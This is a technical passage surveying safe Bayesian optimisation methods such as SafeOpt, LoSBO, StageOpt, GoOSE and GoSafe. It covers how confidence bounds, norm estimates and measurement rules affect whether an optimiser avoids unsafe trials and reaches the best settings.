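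### Constant multipliers and unsafe trials

Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proven bound instead of a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested how using such a constant affects safety.

They first tested the intervals alone, using 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements. With β = 2 and the correct kernel, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, though the number varied widely between functions.

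An interval that misses f causes harm only if the agent acts on it, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average, which made much of the range unsafe, and gave the agent a slope limit 10 per cent above the true maximum. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 included an unsafe trial. None did with the formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, using the true norm and δ = 0.01. With a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, the number rose to 1,338, although it should be about 100 at most for δ = 0.01.

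That function was the worst of the 100. The averages are much lower, but the agents that stayed safe often failed to explore:

| How the agent set β | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, norm 10 (true) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
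| Formula, norm 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the value of the option the agent would recommend, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum.

With the understated norm, the average of 0.859 per cent is within the 1 per cent that a δ of 0.01 allows, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. A user has only one function, and its rate may be above 1 per cent. The user also cannot find a suitable β by trial and error, because that would risk the unsafe trials the method is meant to prevent.

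Doubling the assumed norm more than doubled the share of runs in which the safe set never grew. Fiedler and colleagues warn of this problem when they say that an overstated norm can leave the algorithm stuck. If an agent assumed a norm of 20 and spent all 20 trials of a run on a single seed, its pessimistic bound there would still be at least 0.45 below its mean, compared with 0.04 for β = 2. The cautious agent therefore can't expand from a seed with a moderate margin within the 20 trials, though a longer run might allow it. Users also can't just choose a very high limit on the norm to be safe, because they don't know what counts as high for a function they haven't seen.

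Nearly a third of the runs could not start even when the formula used the true norm. A norm describes the whole function, including parts the agent will never visit, and the formula has to cover the worst function with that norm. A valid guarantee can therefore severely restrict exploration even when the user makes no mistake.

These are random functions in one dimension, and many published applications with a constant β have gone well. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from the two findings together that SafeOpt, as engineers run it, produces cautious behaviour rather than hard safety. Cautious behaviour may be enough for a robot that can survive an occasional fall.

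### Certifying without the norm

If safety depends on a number that nobody can supply, one remedy is to stop using it for safety. Fiedler and colleagues do this in an algorithm called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a trial at x that returns y, it certifies every option x′ with

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

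This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz test with the pessimistic bound replaced by y − E, the lowest value f can have at x. If both limits are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process only helps decide which certified option to try next, so a user can adjust β or refit the kernel mid-run without putting anyone at risk.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO with β = 2 made no unsafe trials. Only 0.018 per cent of its runs failed to start, and its final performance was 90.90 per cent, compared with 82.45 per cent for SafeOpt with the true norm. It also outperformed SafeOpt when the researchers gave both algorithms a kernel with the wrong length scale, the distance over which the model expects values to be similar. When that distance was four times too long, SafeOpt made unsafe trials because its formula for β, though sound, is valid only with the right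 kernel.

LoSBO can also stall, because it judges each measurement separately and so cannot average away the noise. Suppose that the errors in the running example are uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, and that E is 0.1. At option 0.80, the agent can certify the next option whenever the error is zero or positive, which takes two trials on average. With E = 0.2, it would need a measurement of at least 0.3. That is the largest possible measurement, and the probability of getting exactly that value is zero, so the set stops growing at 0.80.

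Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering an E of twice the noise limit, and they used this value in their tests. Without the extra allowance, a noisy measurement of a safe option near the threshold could fall below it and trigger a needless emergency stop. The noise in their tests never exceeded 0.01, so the extra allowance was only a small disadvantage, but it would be a larger one in a noisier system.

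LoSBO also lacks a proof that it will explore everything it could. SafeOpt's proof relies on using the same intervals to certify safety and to choose trials, and LoSBO separates the two. The LoSBO paper suggests that the algorithm may fail to explore properly on some functions, though none appeared in its experiments.

Researchers disagree about whether L and E are any easier to supply. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* argues that engineers can often derive L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and that control engineers have long relied on such limits. Tokmak and colleagues reply that both are usually unknown and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating a norm. Fiedler and colleagues are more convincing where L has a physical meaning, such as the largest change in braking distance per unit of pressure. Where the options are abstract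 controller gains, L may be as much of a guess as the norm, and setting it too high causes the same short steps and early stops as a coarse grid.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and try to learn it, but finite data can only give a lower bound on it. Among all functions that pass through a set of exact measurements, one has the smallest norm, and a computer can find it. The true function also passes through them, so its norm must be at least as large. This lower bound rises towards the true norm as measurements accumulate, but safety requires an upper bound, which needs an assumption about how the function behaves between the measurements.

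*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) uses the data to estimate an upper limit on the norm of f. Its algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the data up to noise. To get the limit, it averages their norms and adds an allowance for having drawn only finitely many functions. A neural network trained on artificial functions provides an initial estimate. The limit is valid with a chosen probability if the average norm of infinitely many such random functions would be at least the norm of f.

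In 2025, Tokmak and colleagues replaced the average with a ranking. They assume that the norm of f is one more draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. A norm near the top of the ranked list therefore exceeds the norm of f with a calculable probability. With 1,000 random functions, their settings let them skip just under 80 of the largest norms and still say, with 99 per cent confidence, that the limit is high enough with a probability of at least 90 per cent. With a δ of 0.01 for the intervals, the guaranteed probability that a whole run is safe is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent. SafeOpt guarantees 99 per cent with the same δ, but only if the user already knows the norm.

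The estimate was too low for only two of 200 artificial test functions, fewer than its guarantee allows. In another test, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt did not find the optimum within the allotted trials when given a norm of 25, and it made unsafe trials when given a norm of 1. The new algorithm, which also estimates separate norms for small regions, found the optimum safely. It also improved the reward on all six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot, without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a high norm mostly explored little or stopped early on these tasks.

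How far this carries over depends on whether the random functions resemble the real one. The user chooses how to generate them, including the range of the weights on the kernel copies, and that choice affects how large their norms are. In the test on 200 functions, the researchers used a broadly similar procedure to generate the functions to be estimated, which favours the method. They concede that in practice f is one fixed function, that nobody can sample from the process that produced it, and that the method therefore imposes a prior belief about f. Instead of guessing the norm directly, the user guesses what kind of function to expect, and data collected during the run can correct part of that guess.

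Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the extrapolation a firmer basis. For a common class of kernels, they prove how quickly the floor approaches the true norm as the measured points become denser, provided that f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. If h_X is the largest distance from any option to its nearest measured point, the squared floor behaves roughly like

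c − c′·h_X^b

Their algorithm computes the floor for several increasingly dense grids, fits c, c′ and b to the results, and uses √c as its estimate of the norm. A second version aims for an upper limit. In 16 cases where the researchers could calculate the true norm, this version gave a value at or above it in 15 and fell short by 0.00007 in the other. They also estimated the norm of a controller for a chemical reactor and fitted a model of the controller to 50 points. The error limits based on that estimate held at all 10,000 points they checked.

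So far the method does not suit an agent that explores under safety constraints. It needs exact measurements, free access to the whole range of options and dense grids, with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and an agent confined to a small certified set has none of these. The method suits problems where a computer can evaluate the function at will, as with the reactor's controller. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy and restricted measurements to future work.

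### Borrowing knowledge from related tasks

A better prior can narrow the intervals without changing β, because it lowers the model's standard deviation. In the earlier example with a perfectly known seed, the standard deviation at option 0.25 was 0.246. Doubling the kernel's length scale would lower it to 0.125, and the largest β that still lets the agent leave its seed would rise from 5.9 to 12. The agent needs a good reason to make this change, because otherwise the intervals would be too narrow and the trials unsafe.

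Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, look for such reasons in data from similar tasks, such as earlier tuning sessions with the same robot under other conditions. They judge each candidate kernel by its calibration and sharpness. To check calibration, they fit the model to the first part of each old data set and test whether its intervals contain the stated share of the remaining measurements. They repeat this test at 20 confidence levels between 80 and 100 per cent. They measure sharpness by the model's average standard deviation on those remaining measurements, with a lower value meaning a sharper model. They choose the sharpest kernel that passes the calibration check at every level.

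A larger kernel variance or a shorter length scale widens the intervals, which almost always improves calibration and always reduces sharpness. This makes it unnecessary to test every combination of settings, which would take a lot of computation. When one combination fails the calibration check, the search can also rule out every combination with narrower intervals, and when one passes, it can skip those with wider intervals. The search therefore narrows to the boundary between combinations that pass and those that fail.

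The chosen kernel then serves as a fallback. A neural network learns a more detailed prior from the old tasks, and a penalty during training keeps this prior close to the fallback where those tasks provide little data. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors made existing safe methods converge faster while the trials remained safe.

The approach assumes that the old tasks are representative of the new one. Its calibration check is also weaker than the condition in the safety proof, which requires f to stay inside the intervals at every option and in every round. A model passes the check if its intervals contain enough of the measurements on average. If the old data come from cautious runs, they contain few measurements near dangerous options, where a mistaken interval does the most harm. The check can expose an overconfident kernel in the explored region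 but provides little evidence about a sudden drop beyond it.

*Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (2023) gives a guarantee for controllers that adapt during operation, explicitly assuming that the error of the learned prior stays within a calibrated range with high probability. A user who doubts this assumption can widen the prior until it holds, but that makes the guarantee conservative again.

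An agent can also copy measurements from one task instead of learning a prior from many. Castell Blasco and Bouton do this for antenna tilt, copying data from a partner antenna to a new one. They had to choose the partner before the new antenna had produced any tilt data, so they compared antennas by their responses to beam width, assuming that those with similar responses would also respond similarly to tilt. The model treats the degree of correlation as an additional input, so a copied point narrows the confidence intervals less than a trial on the new antenna does.

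The simulations covered 15 networks with ten starting points each. With the best-matched partner, the agent found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt-MC, which could save a week on a live network with one trial a day. For beam width, the two were about equally fast. With badly matched partners, whose correlation averaged 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beam width, the copied data neither helped nor slowed the search.

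That comparison measures how fast the agent finds good settings, so it is weaker evidence about safety. A misleading partner could make an unsafe tilt look safe before the agent has enough trials of its own to correct the model. Castell Blasco and Bouton also set β to 2 in a formula that uses its square root, so the confidence bounds extend only about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. They suggest refusing partners below a minimum correlation, but leave that safeguard to future work.

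## When the agent measures in the wrong places

An agent may have dozens of trials left and need only two of them at one option on the edge of its certified set to expand that set, yet spend them all elsewhere. The set then stops growing before it reaches the reachable limit. The confidence bounds would have allowed it to grow, so the problem is the agent's rule for choosing where to measure.

In the following invented example, options with low values lie between the seed and the best option. The function f is both the reward and the safety function, the threshold is 0, and the only seed is option 0.

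| Option | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The agent knows that f changes by at most 0.2 between neighbouring options. With β = 2 and noise of 0.1, the interval for an option tried n times extends 0.2/√n on either side of the average. To keep the arithmetic simple, every average equals the true value, untried options take their bounds from their neighbours, and the agent breaks ties by choosing the leftmost option.

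To certify option 3, the agent needs a pessimistic bound of at least 0.2 at option 2, which takes three trials there. Crossing from option 3 to option 4 takes another three trials. An agent that wasted no trials would try option 6, the best one, on its 11th trial.

### Following the reward

The simplest way to make an ordinary optimiser safe is to let it choose only among certified options. Sui and colleagues tested this idea as SAFE-UCB, which at each step tries the certified option with the highest optimistic bound.

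In the example, SAFE-UCB tries option 2 once, on its fourth trial, and the optimistic bound for that option falls to 0.52. Option 0 is truly worth 0.55, so its optimistic bound never drops that low, and the agent never returns to option 2. The agent needed two more trials of option 2 to extend the certified set beyond it. However long the run, the set ends at option 2, and the agent gets 0.55 instead of the 0.90 it could have had.

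Sui and colleagues observed the same failure in their synthetic test. They drew 100 random functions on a 50 by 50 grid and ran each algorithm from 100 different safe seeds per function, for 100 trials a run. On average, SafeOpt's best trial came closer to the best reachable value than SAFE-UCB's did. In some runs, SAFE-UCB neglected boundary points whose values lay just above the threshold and got stuck at a local optimum. They report only the average, so we can't tell how often this happened. On real data the difference was small. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than SAFE-UCB, and the two performed similarly on the data from injured rats.

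Those tests were mild because the reward and the safety function were the same. In 2024, Bottero and colleagues separated the two. They took another standard optimiser, max-value entropy search, which measures wherever a trial would reveal most about the highest reward, and restricted it to certified options. On 50 random functions that served as both reward and safety function, it did about as well as SafeOpt, because the edge of the certified set often happened to be a promising place to look for a high reward. When they drew the two functions independently, it did very poorly. A reward-driven agent expands its certified set only by coincidence, and there is little reason to expect that coincidence in robotics, where speed and stability are different quantities.

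### Measuring the whole boundary

SafeOpt avoids this trap because its candidates include the expanders, whatever their reward. In the example, the agent measures the candidate with the widest interval on each trial. This takes it through the passage, and it tries option 6 on trial 21.

By trial 15, the agent has measured each of the options from −2 to 2 three times, because under optimistic assumptions all five could still certify another option, and their intervals all shrink at the same rate. Five trials would have been enough, one each at options 0 and 1 and three at option 2. The trials at options −2 and −1 went towards certifying option −3, which is safe but worth only 0.05, and which the agent could certify only after 25 trials at option −2.

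On a line, the certified set has two ends. In two dimensions its boundary is a curve, and in more dimensions a surface, so the agent can waste far more trials on parts of the boundary where expanding the set isn't useful.

SafeOpt also compares the widths of confidence intervals that may be on different scales. If the reward varies ten times as much as the safety function, the widest interval will usually belong to the reward, and the agent will rarely choose measurements that help expand the safe set.

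### StageOpt: expand first, then optimise

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, dealt with the problem of scale with StageOpt, an algorithm that splits the run into two stages. In the first stage, the agent ignores the reward and always measures the expander with the widest safety interval. In the second, it chooses the certified option with the highest optimistic bound on the reward, as SAFE-UCB does. The certified set should be complete by then, so neglecting its boundary does no harm.

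A proof like SafeOpt's covers StageOpt's first stage, which ends once no expander has a confidence interval wider than ε. Experiments compared the two algorithms on 30 sets of random functions over a 25 by 25 grid, with safety functions that varied a tenth as much as the reward. Both algorithms ran on each set from ten seeds, for 100 trials per seed. StageOpt's certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found good options sooner. Part of its advantage comes from the second stage, in which it directly pursues high rewards, while SafeOpt keeps reducing its uncertainty about every option that might still be the best.

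In the passage example, expanding first wastes many trials. With an ε of 0.1, the agent certifies option 6 on trial 20 but does not try it, because no option further right is left to certify. It goes back to the left-hand end and tries options −2, −1 and 0 for 39 trials, until their intervals are narrow enough. These trials certify nothing, since the pessimistic bound at option −2 is then 0.19 and certifying option −3 requires 0.20. The agent first tries option 6 on trial 60.

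In their own tests, the researchers used a quicker stopping rule, which ended the first stage after ten trials without growth, or after 80 trials at most. In the example, ten trials pass without growth and the rule ends the expansion after trial 14, one trial before the agent would have certified option 3. The second stage then never returns to option 2, and the agent is stuck exactly as SAFE-UCB was.

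StageOpt has also worked on a patient with tetraplegia, who did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks, each with one stimulation pattern from a 32-channel electrode. The algorithm used comparisons between trials to choose the electrode pattern, while the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. None of the patterns was unsafe. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the agent had found the whole safe region, and after about 400, the fitted utility rose clearly above that of the physicians' best choice.

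The safety record over so many trials is encouraging. The comparison with the physicians is weaker evidence, because it involves one patient and the algorithm assumes that the response to stimulation does not change. If the patient's grip improved with ten weeks of practice, later patterns would look better for that reason alone. Expanding first was also slow, since the agent took more than half of the 564 trials to cover the safe region.

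### GoOSE: certify only what a goal requires

If the agent only has to reach one good option, it does not need the whole safe region. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces an algorithm based on this idea, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). It can be added to any existing optimiser that ignores safety.

GoOSE maintains the two sets that *Safe Stochastic Explorer* later adapted: the certified safe set and an optimistic set of options that the agent might still certify, here at accuracy ε. A run then proceeds as follows:

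1. The unsafe optimiser suggests an option from the optimistic set.
2. If the option is already certified, the agent tries it and gives the result to the optimiser.
3. If it is not, the agent ranks the uncertified options by how useful they are for reaching the suggestion, for example by their distance from it along a path.
4. The agent finds the highest-ranked option that a single measurement could certify on an optimistic view. Among the certified options that could do this, it measures the one with the widest interval.
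5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has certified the suggestion or the suggestion has dropped out of the optimistic set. In the latter case the optimiser has to suggest something else.

If the optimiser suggests option 6 in the passage example, the agent makes only one unnecessary trial, its second at option 1. It tries option 6 on trial 12.

| Rule | Trial on which the agent first tries option 6 |
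|---|---|
| Shortest possible route | 11 |
| GoOSE, with option 6 as the suggestion | 12 |
| SafeOpt | 21 |
| StageOpt, expansion to accuracy 0.1 | 60 |
| StageOpt, expansion until ten trials without growth | never |
| SAFE-UCB | never |

This advantage depends on a good suggestion. Had the optimiser suggested option −4, the agent would have needed at least 12 trials at option −2 alone before it could rule that option out. A long series of such suggestions would force it to explore the whole boundary. Turchetta and colleagues prove that even then the number of safety measurements stays within a limit of the same kind as SafeOpt's, whichever ranking the agent uses. After those measurements, the optimiser behaves as if it had started with the safe set, so it keeps its own guarantees.

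In tests on 40 random functions of one variable and ten of two variables, with an optimistic optimiser suggesting points, GoOSE's average shortfall from the best reachable value fell faster than that of SafeOpt or StageOpt. The gap was wider in two dimensions, where there is more irrelevant boundary. This measure favours GoOSE somewhat, because an average over all trials penalises every visit to a low-value boundary point, even a useful one. It is still reasonable for a patient or a machine in service, where each poor trial does some harm.

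GoOSE can also look for a safe path across a map. On simulated Martian terrain, with 64 pairs of start and goal, it found its first safe path with 30 per cent of the samples needed by an earlier algorithm without goals. A third algorithm needed 38 per cent as many samples as the earlier one and had a much lower exploration cost than GoOSE, but it is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

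### Measuring what reveals most about safety

All of these rules use the width of an interval to judge how useful a measurement would be. Bottero, Luis and colleagues pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) that width is only a proxy for usefulness. The agent needs to learn whether options outside the certified set are safe, and measuring where the interval is wide inside the set may reveal little about that.

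Their criterion starts from the probability p that an uncertified option z is unsafe. The uncertainty about this yes-or-no question is its entropy:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is one half. For each certified option x, the agent calculates how much a trial there would reduce the entropy at z, averaged over the results the trial might return. It then chooses the pair of x and z with the largest reduction and measures x. The exact average has no closed formula, so the researchers approximate the entropy by

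H ≈ ln 2 · exp(−(μ/σ)²/(π ln 2))

where μ is the model's mean at z, measured from the threshold, and σ is its standard deviation there. With this approximation the agent can calculate the average directly.

In the first worked example, one trial at option 0 left option 1 with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so p was about 0.13 and the entropy was 0.39. On average, a trial at option 0.5 would reduce the entropy by 0.22 and a trial at option 0.25 would reduce it by 0.14, but repeating the trial at option 0 would reduce it by only 0.0006. SafeOpt also chose option 0.5, but it needed L to identify the expanders, whereas this criterion needs only the Gaussian process.

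The criterion drives expansion but doesn't account for reward. In 2024, Bottero and colleagues combined it with max-value entropy search. For each certified option, the agent calculates how much a trial there would reveal about the safety of some other option and how much it would reveal about the highest reward in the certified set. Both quantities measure information, so the agent can compare them and try the option with the largest value of either.

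Either part on its own wastes trials. The exploitation part measures at the boundary only while the best option might plausibly be there. In the passage example, the probability that option 2 is better than option 0 is about 5 per cent after one trial of each, and about 1 per cent after two. Another trial at option 2 would then add almost no information about the highest certified reward, so the agent turns to the interior and expansion ends. The exploration part, by contrast, keeps measuring near the boundary even after the set can no longer expand. It turns to the interior, where the best option may be, only after reducing the uncertainty near the boundary to very low values.

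When the agent considers both information about safety and information about the highest reward, it turns to one when there is little left to learn about the other. Repeated trials at option 0 leave less to learn about the highest reward, until the agent can learn more by returning to option 2 to find out whether option 3 is safe. Trials at an unpromising border, such as option −2, also leave less to learn about safety, so the agent eventually moves elsewhere. Bottero and colleagues proved that, for a finite list of options and a simplified version of the exploitation part, the combined rule certifies the best reachable option and learns its value to any chosen accuracy.

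### How much the information criterion gains

In the 2022 tests, Bottero and colleagues compared the exploration part with StageOpt's first stage on 100 random functions of two variables. It certified a safe set at least as large as StageOpt's for every value of L they tried. But it did only about as well as a variant of StageOpt that identifies expanders from the Gaussian process instead of from L. On these functions, most of the gain seems to come from dropping L rather than from measuring information.

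A test on a simpler function showed how a wrong value of L misdirects the agent. The safety function e⁻ˣ + 0.05 rises steeply to the left and approaches the threshold slowly to the right. When L was too low, StageOpt counted nearly every option as an expander and spent trials on the left, where they were unlikely to expand the set. When L was too high, it found no expanders once the function came close to the threshold on the right, and stopped.

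The 2024 test function on which a wrong L slowed SafeOpt contains a real low passage, which runs from the seed at 0 to 2.3. The best reachable option lies beyond the passage, and a modest local optimum lies on the other side of the seed, at −2.5. The combined rule first explored the left. Once it had measured the local optimum well enough, the passage offered more information, so the rule crossed it and reached the better region. Max-value entropy search restricted to certified options spent most of its trials around the local optimum, much as SAFE-UCB does in the invented example.

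On random functions and a simulated rotary pendulum, the combined rule performed about as well as SafeOpt, and it was clearly better when some measurements were noisier than others. In one test with four and six dimensions, two equally good optima lay on opposite sides of the seed, and the noise was stronger on one side. SafeOpt-style rules use only the model's uncertainty, so they sampled both sides about equally and stayed in a small region around the seed. The information criterion also accounts for the noise, so it favours more informative measurements.

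The criterion has two drawbacks. The agent must search over pairs of options, which doubles the dimension of the search space. The comparison between the two parts also works best when reward and safety have similar scales, so the criterion does not fully solve the problem that led to StageOpt.

### Newer measurement rules

*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) generalises the idea of measuring in one place to learn about another. The user specifies a set of target options, which may lie outside the certified set, and the agent measures the certified option that most reduces its uncertainty about f at those targets. If the targets are the options that might still be the best, certified or not, the agent expands the certified set only towards options where a high reward is plausible. This resembles GoOSE but doesn't need a separate optimiser or a ranking.

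Hübotter and colleagues divide the uncertainty at a target into two parts. The first would remain even if the agent knew f perfectly at every certified option, so even the best choice of measurements cannot remove it until the certified set grows. In the earlier example, this part was the standard deviation of 0.246 that no number of trials at the seed could remove. The second part shrinks as the agent takes more measurements, and shrinks faster when there are fewer targets. They report better sample efficiency than earlier methods in safe Bayesian optimisation.

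Much of the work since then has improved the confidence bounds but kept SafeOpt's way of choosing measurements. Tokmak and colleagues, in their work on noise models, still measure where the confidence interval is widest among expanders and possible maximisers. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) and *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) also keep these two sets. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety functions and takes both sets from SafeOpt-MC. Better bounds let each measurement certify more, but an agent with this rule will still take measurements around the whole boundary.

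Two recent methods extend the choice between separate stages and a combined rule to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy for a whole sequence of actions. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows StageOpt's order. The agent gives a policy a pair of targets, one for reward and one for safety cost. It first expands the set of safe pairs and then looks for the best pair within that set. Because the agent searches over only two numbers, the set's boundary is short enough to explore in full.

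*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) drops the separate expansion stage. Its agent maximises the sum of the ordinary reward, a bonus for learning about the system and a bonus for expanding the set of safe policies. The paper proves that this objective leads to expansion. The agent can pursue reward from the start, but the user has to choose a weight for each bonus.

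## Safe regions cut off by unsafe ones

An agent can choose its measurements well and still miss the best option, because unsafe options may lie on every route to it. *GoSafe* points out that even a simple linear control system can have several separate regions of safe settings. If the seed lies in one region and the best option in another, it is outside the reachable set, and SafeOpt meets its guarantee without ever trying the best option.

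### Why Lipschitz steps stop at a gap

Suppose the safety function in the running example still falls as f(x) = 1 − x up to 1.25, then rises at the same rate. With a threshold of 0, the options from 0 to 1 are safe, those between 1 and 1.5 are unsafe, and those from 1.5 onwards are safe again. The agent starts at option 0 and can try any option on the line.

A certified option x has the safety margin m = f(x) − h. If the intervals are valid, the pessimistic bound at x is no higher than f(x), so the Lipschitz test can certify only options within a distance of m/L. Every option z within that distance is truly safe, because

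f(z) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, z) ≥ f(x) − m = h

In one dimension these options form an interval around x, and in more dimensions a ball. The straight line from x to a newly certified option stays inside the ball, so it contains only safe options. Joining the lines from successive steps gives an unbroken path of safe options from the seed to any option the agent certifies. The agent therefore can't certify anything in a region if every path to it from the seed passes through an unsafe option.

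| Certified option | Safety margin | Farthest option it can certify, L = 1 | Farthest option it can certify, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 |

The table assumes the agent knows f exactly at each certified option, so more measurements would not help. A lower L would not help either, because 1 is the smallest correct value. With L = 0.5, the first step would reach option 2 and cross the gap, but would also certify every unsafe option in the gap.

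### Where the proof no longer applies

A coarse grid may have no options inside the gap. Suppose the only options are 0 and 2, with values of 1 and 0.5, so f changes by an average of 0.25 per unit of distance between them. An agent with L = 0.25 can certify option 2 from option 0, since 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, without trying anything unsafe. But choosing that L requires already knowing that f recovers on the far side of the gap. A limit on the slope of the whole curve has to be at least 1, so the test gives −1 at best and the agent can't certify option 2.

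Another exception arises with several safety functions, because SafeOpt-MC may use a different certified neighbour for each function. Suppose L = 1, the thresholds are 0, and an option C lies one unit from each of two certified options, A and B, with the lines CA and CB at right angles. The first function is 1 at A and the second is 1 at B, so both must be at least 0 at C, which is just enough to certify it. Halfway between A and C, the distance to B is 1.12, so the second function could be as low as −0.12 there. The first function could be equally low halfway between B and C. For some pairs of functions, no safe path connects the safe patch containing C to A or B, so the agent is right to certify C but crosses the gap by luck.

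The ball argument says nothing about the direct test, which does not use L. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, found a limit for this case too. With most kernels, the correlation between two options fades with distance. Far from all measurements, the model's mean therefore returns to its prior average and its standard deviation to its prior value. Suppose that the prior average is 0, the prior variance is 1, and the measured values are of ordinary size on that scale. If a new option has a correlation of at most δ with each of N measured options, the model's probability that the new option is safe is at most

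Φ( (Nδ/σₙ² − h) / √(1 − Nδ²/σₙ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In their example there are ten measurements, the noise variance is 0.01 and the threshold is 0. A correlation of 0.002 makes the expression about Φ(2), which is what an agent with β = 2 requires. With the kernel that they fitted, the correlation drops to 0.002 at a distance of 0.563. The two safe regions lie about 0.7 apart, so the agent cannot certify the second one.

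This limit moves outwards as data accumulate. With 100 measurements, the correlation would have to be below 0.0002, and the distance grows to about 0.72, so the formula alone would no longer rule out a crossing. Li and colleagues note that the formula is a worst case and that the certified regions are smaller in practice. In their example, more measurements in the first region barely changed the certified set.

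A periodic kernel is a real exception, because its correlation doesn't fade with distance. Take the kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/4))

which returns to 1 whenever two options are 4 units apart. In the earlier example, one measurement of 1.5 at option 0 gave a pessimistic bound of 1.29 there. With the periodic kernel, the bound at option 4 is also 1.29, while at option 2 it is −1.78. The agent can therefore certify option 4 immediately, even if everything around option 2 is unsafe. The certificate is valid only if f really repeats itself every 4 units. That could be a reasonable assumption for an angle, but for most settings nobody would have grounds for it.

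The direct test can also cross a gap if the threshold is very low compared with the prior. With a prior average of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1, a threshold of −3 and β = 2, an option the agent knows nothing about has a pessimistic bound of −2, which is above the threshold, so it passes. Li and colleagues set this case aside because every option then counts as safe under the model until data show otherwise.

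### A best setting that the agent never tries

Gas turbines can suffer from thermoacoustic instability, in which sound waves and the flame amplify each other until the pulsations damage the machine. In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) used SafeOpt to tune controllers that suppress these pulsations in laboratory combustors. To show how a gap between safe regions can trap the algorithm, they also ran it on an invented function with a single setting between 0 and 16. The safe settings run from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best one is at 14.

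The agent started on the left. It certified settings with the direct test, two standard deviations from the mean, using a kernel whose correlation fades with distance. It found the best setting in the left region but never reached the right region. According to the formulas in the paper, the safety measure rises from about 4 at setting 9 to about 5.3 near 10.75, then falls. The objective is about 101 at the best setting on the left, near 7.5, and about −155 at setting 14.

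Dharmaputra and colleagues conclude that the agent may miss the best setting unless its seed set includes points in every safe region or it is allowed to try some unsafe settings. Seeding every region is the simplest remedy, but it requires the engineer to already know where the regions are. Recent versions of SafeOpt have the same limitation. Castell Blasco and Bouton's antenna agent uses the direct test and stops when it can find neither new safe settings nor any possible improvement. If unsafe settings separated two safe regions, it could stop after exploring only the first.

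### GoSafe: interrupting a dangerous trial

GoSafe drops SafeOpt's premise that nobody can interrupt a trial. A robot with a bad controller usually takes some time to get into danger, and a computer that watches its position and speed can take over before then. GoSafe models safety as a function of the controller's settings and of the state in which a trial starts, and works in three stages:

1. The agent runs SafeOpt on the settings, always starting from the normal starting state.
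2. When this yields nothing more, the agent also varies the starting state. It certifies pairs of a setting and a state, ignoring reward, and so learns from which states a known controller can keep the system safe. Those controllers become its backup policies.
3. The agent then tries settings that it has not certified, starting from a certified state. If the system reaches the border of the certified states, the computer switches to a backup policy for the state it is in.

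If a trial in the third stage ends without a switch, the agent adds its setting to the certified safe set and returns to the first stage to explore around it. The agent sets interrupted settings aside but may retry them later, because an interruption doesn't prove that the trial would have failed. If the agent went straight to the third stage, it would know few states from which it could recover and would interrupt most trials. The second stage can sometimes cross a gap by itself, since two regions that are separate when trials begin from the normal starting state may be connected through other starting states.

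GoSafe's guarantee that no trial is unsafe is as strong as SafeOpt's, and it relies on smoothness with respect to both settings and states. To find the best settings, GoSafe also requires that the system, when it starts from its normal state and uses those settings, never touches the border of the largest set that the agent could certify. If the best controller lets a pole swing briefly past that border before catching it, the agent interrupts the trial every time and never learns that the pole would have recovered. GoSafe does not need a safe path through the settings, but the best controller has to stay among states from which the agent can recover.

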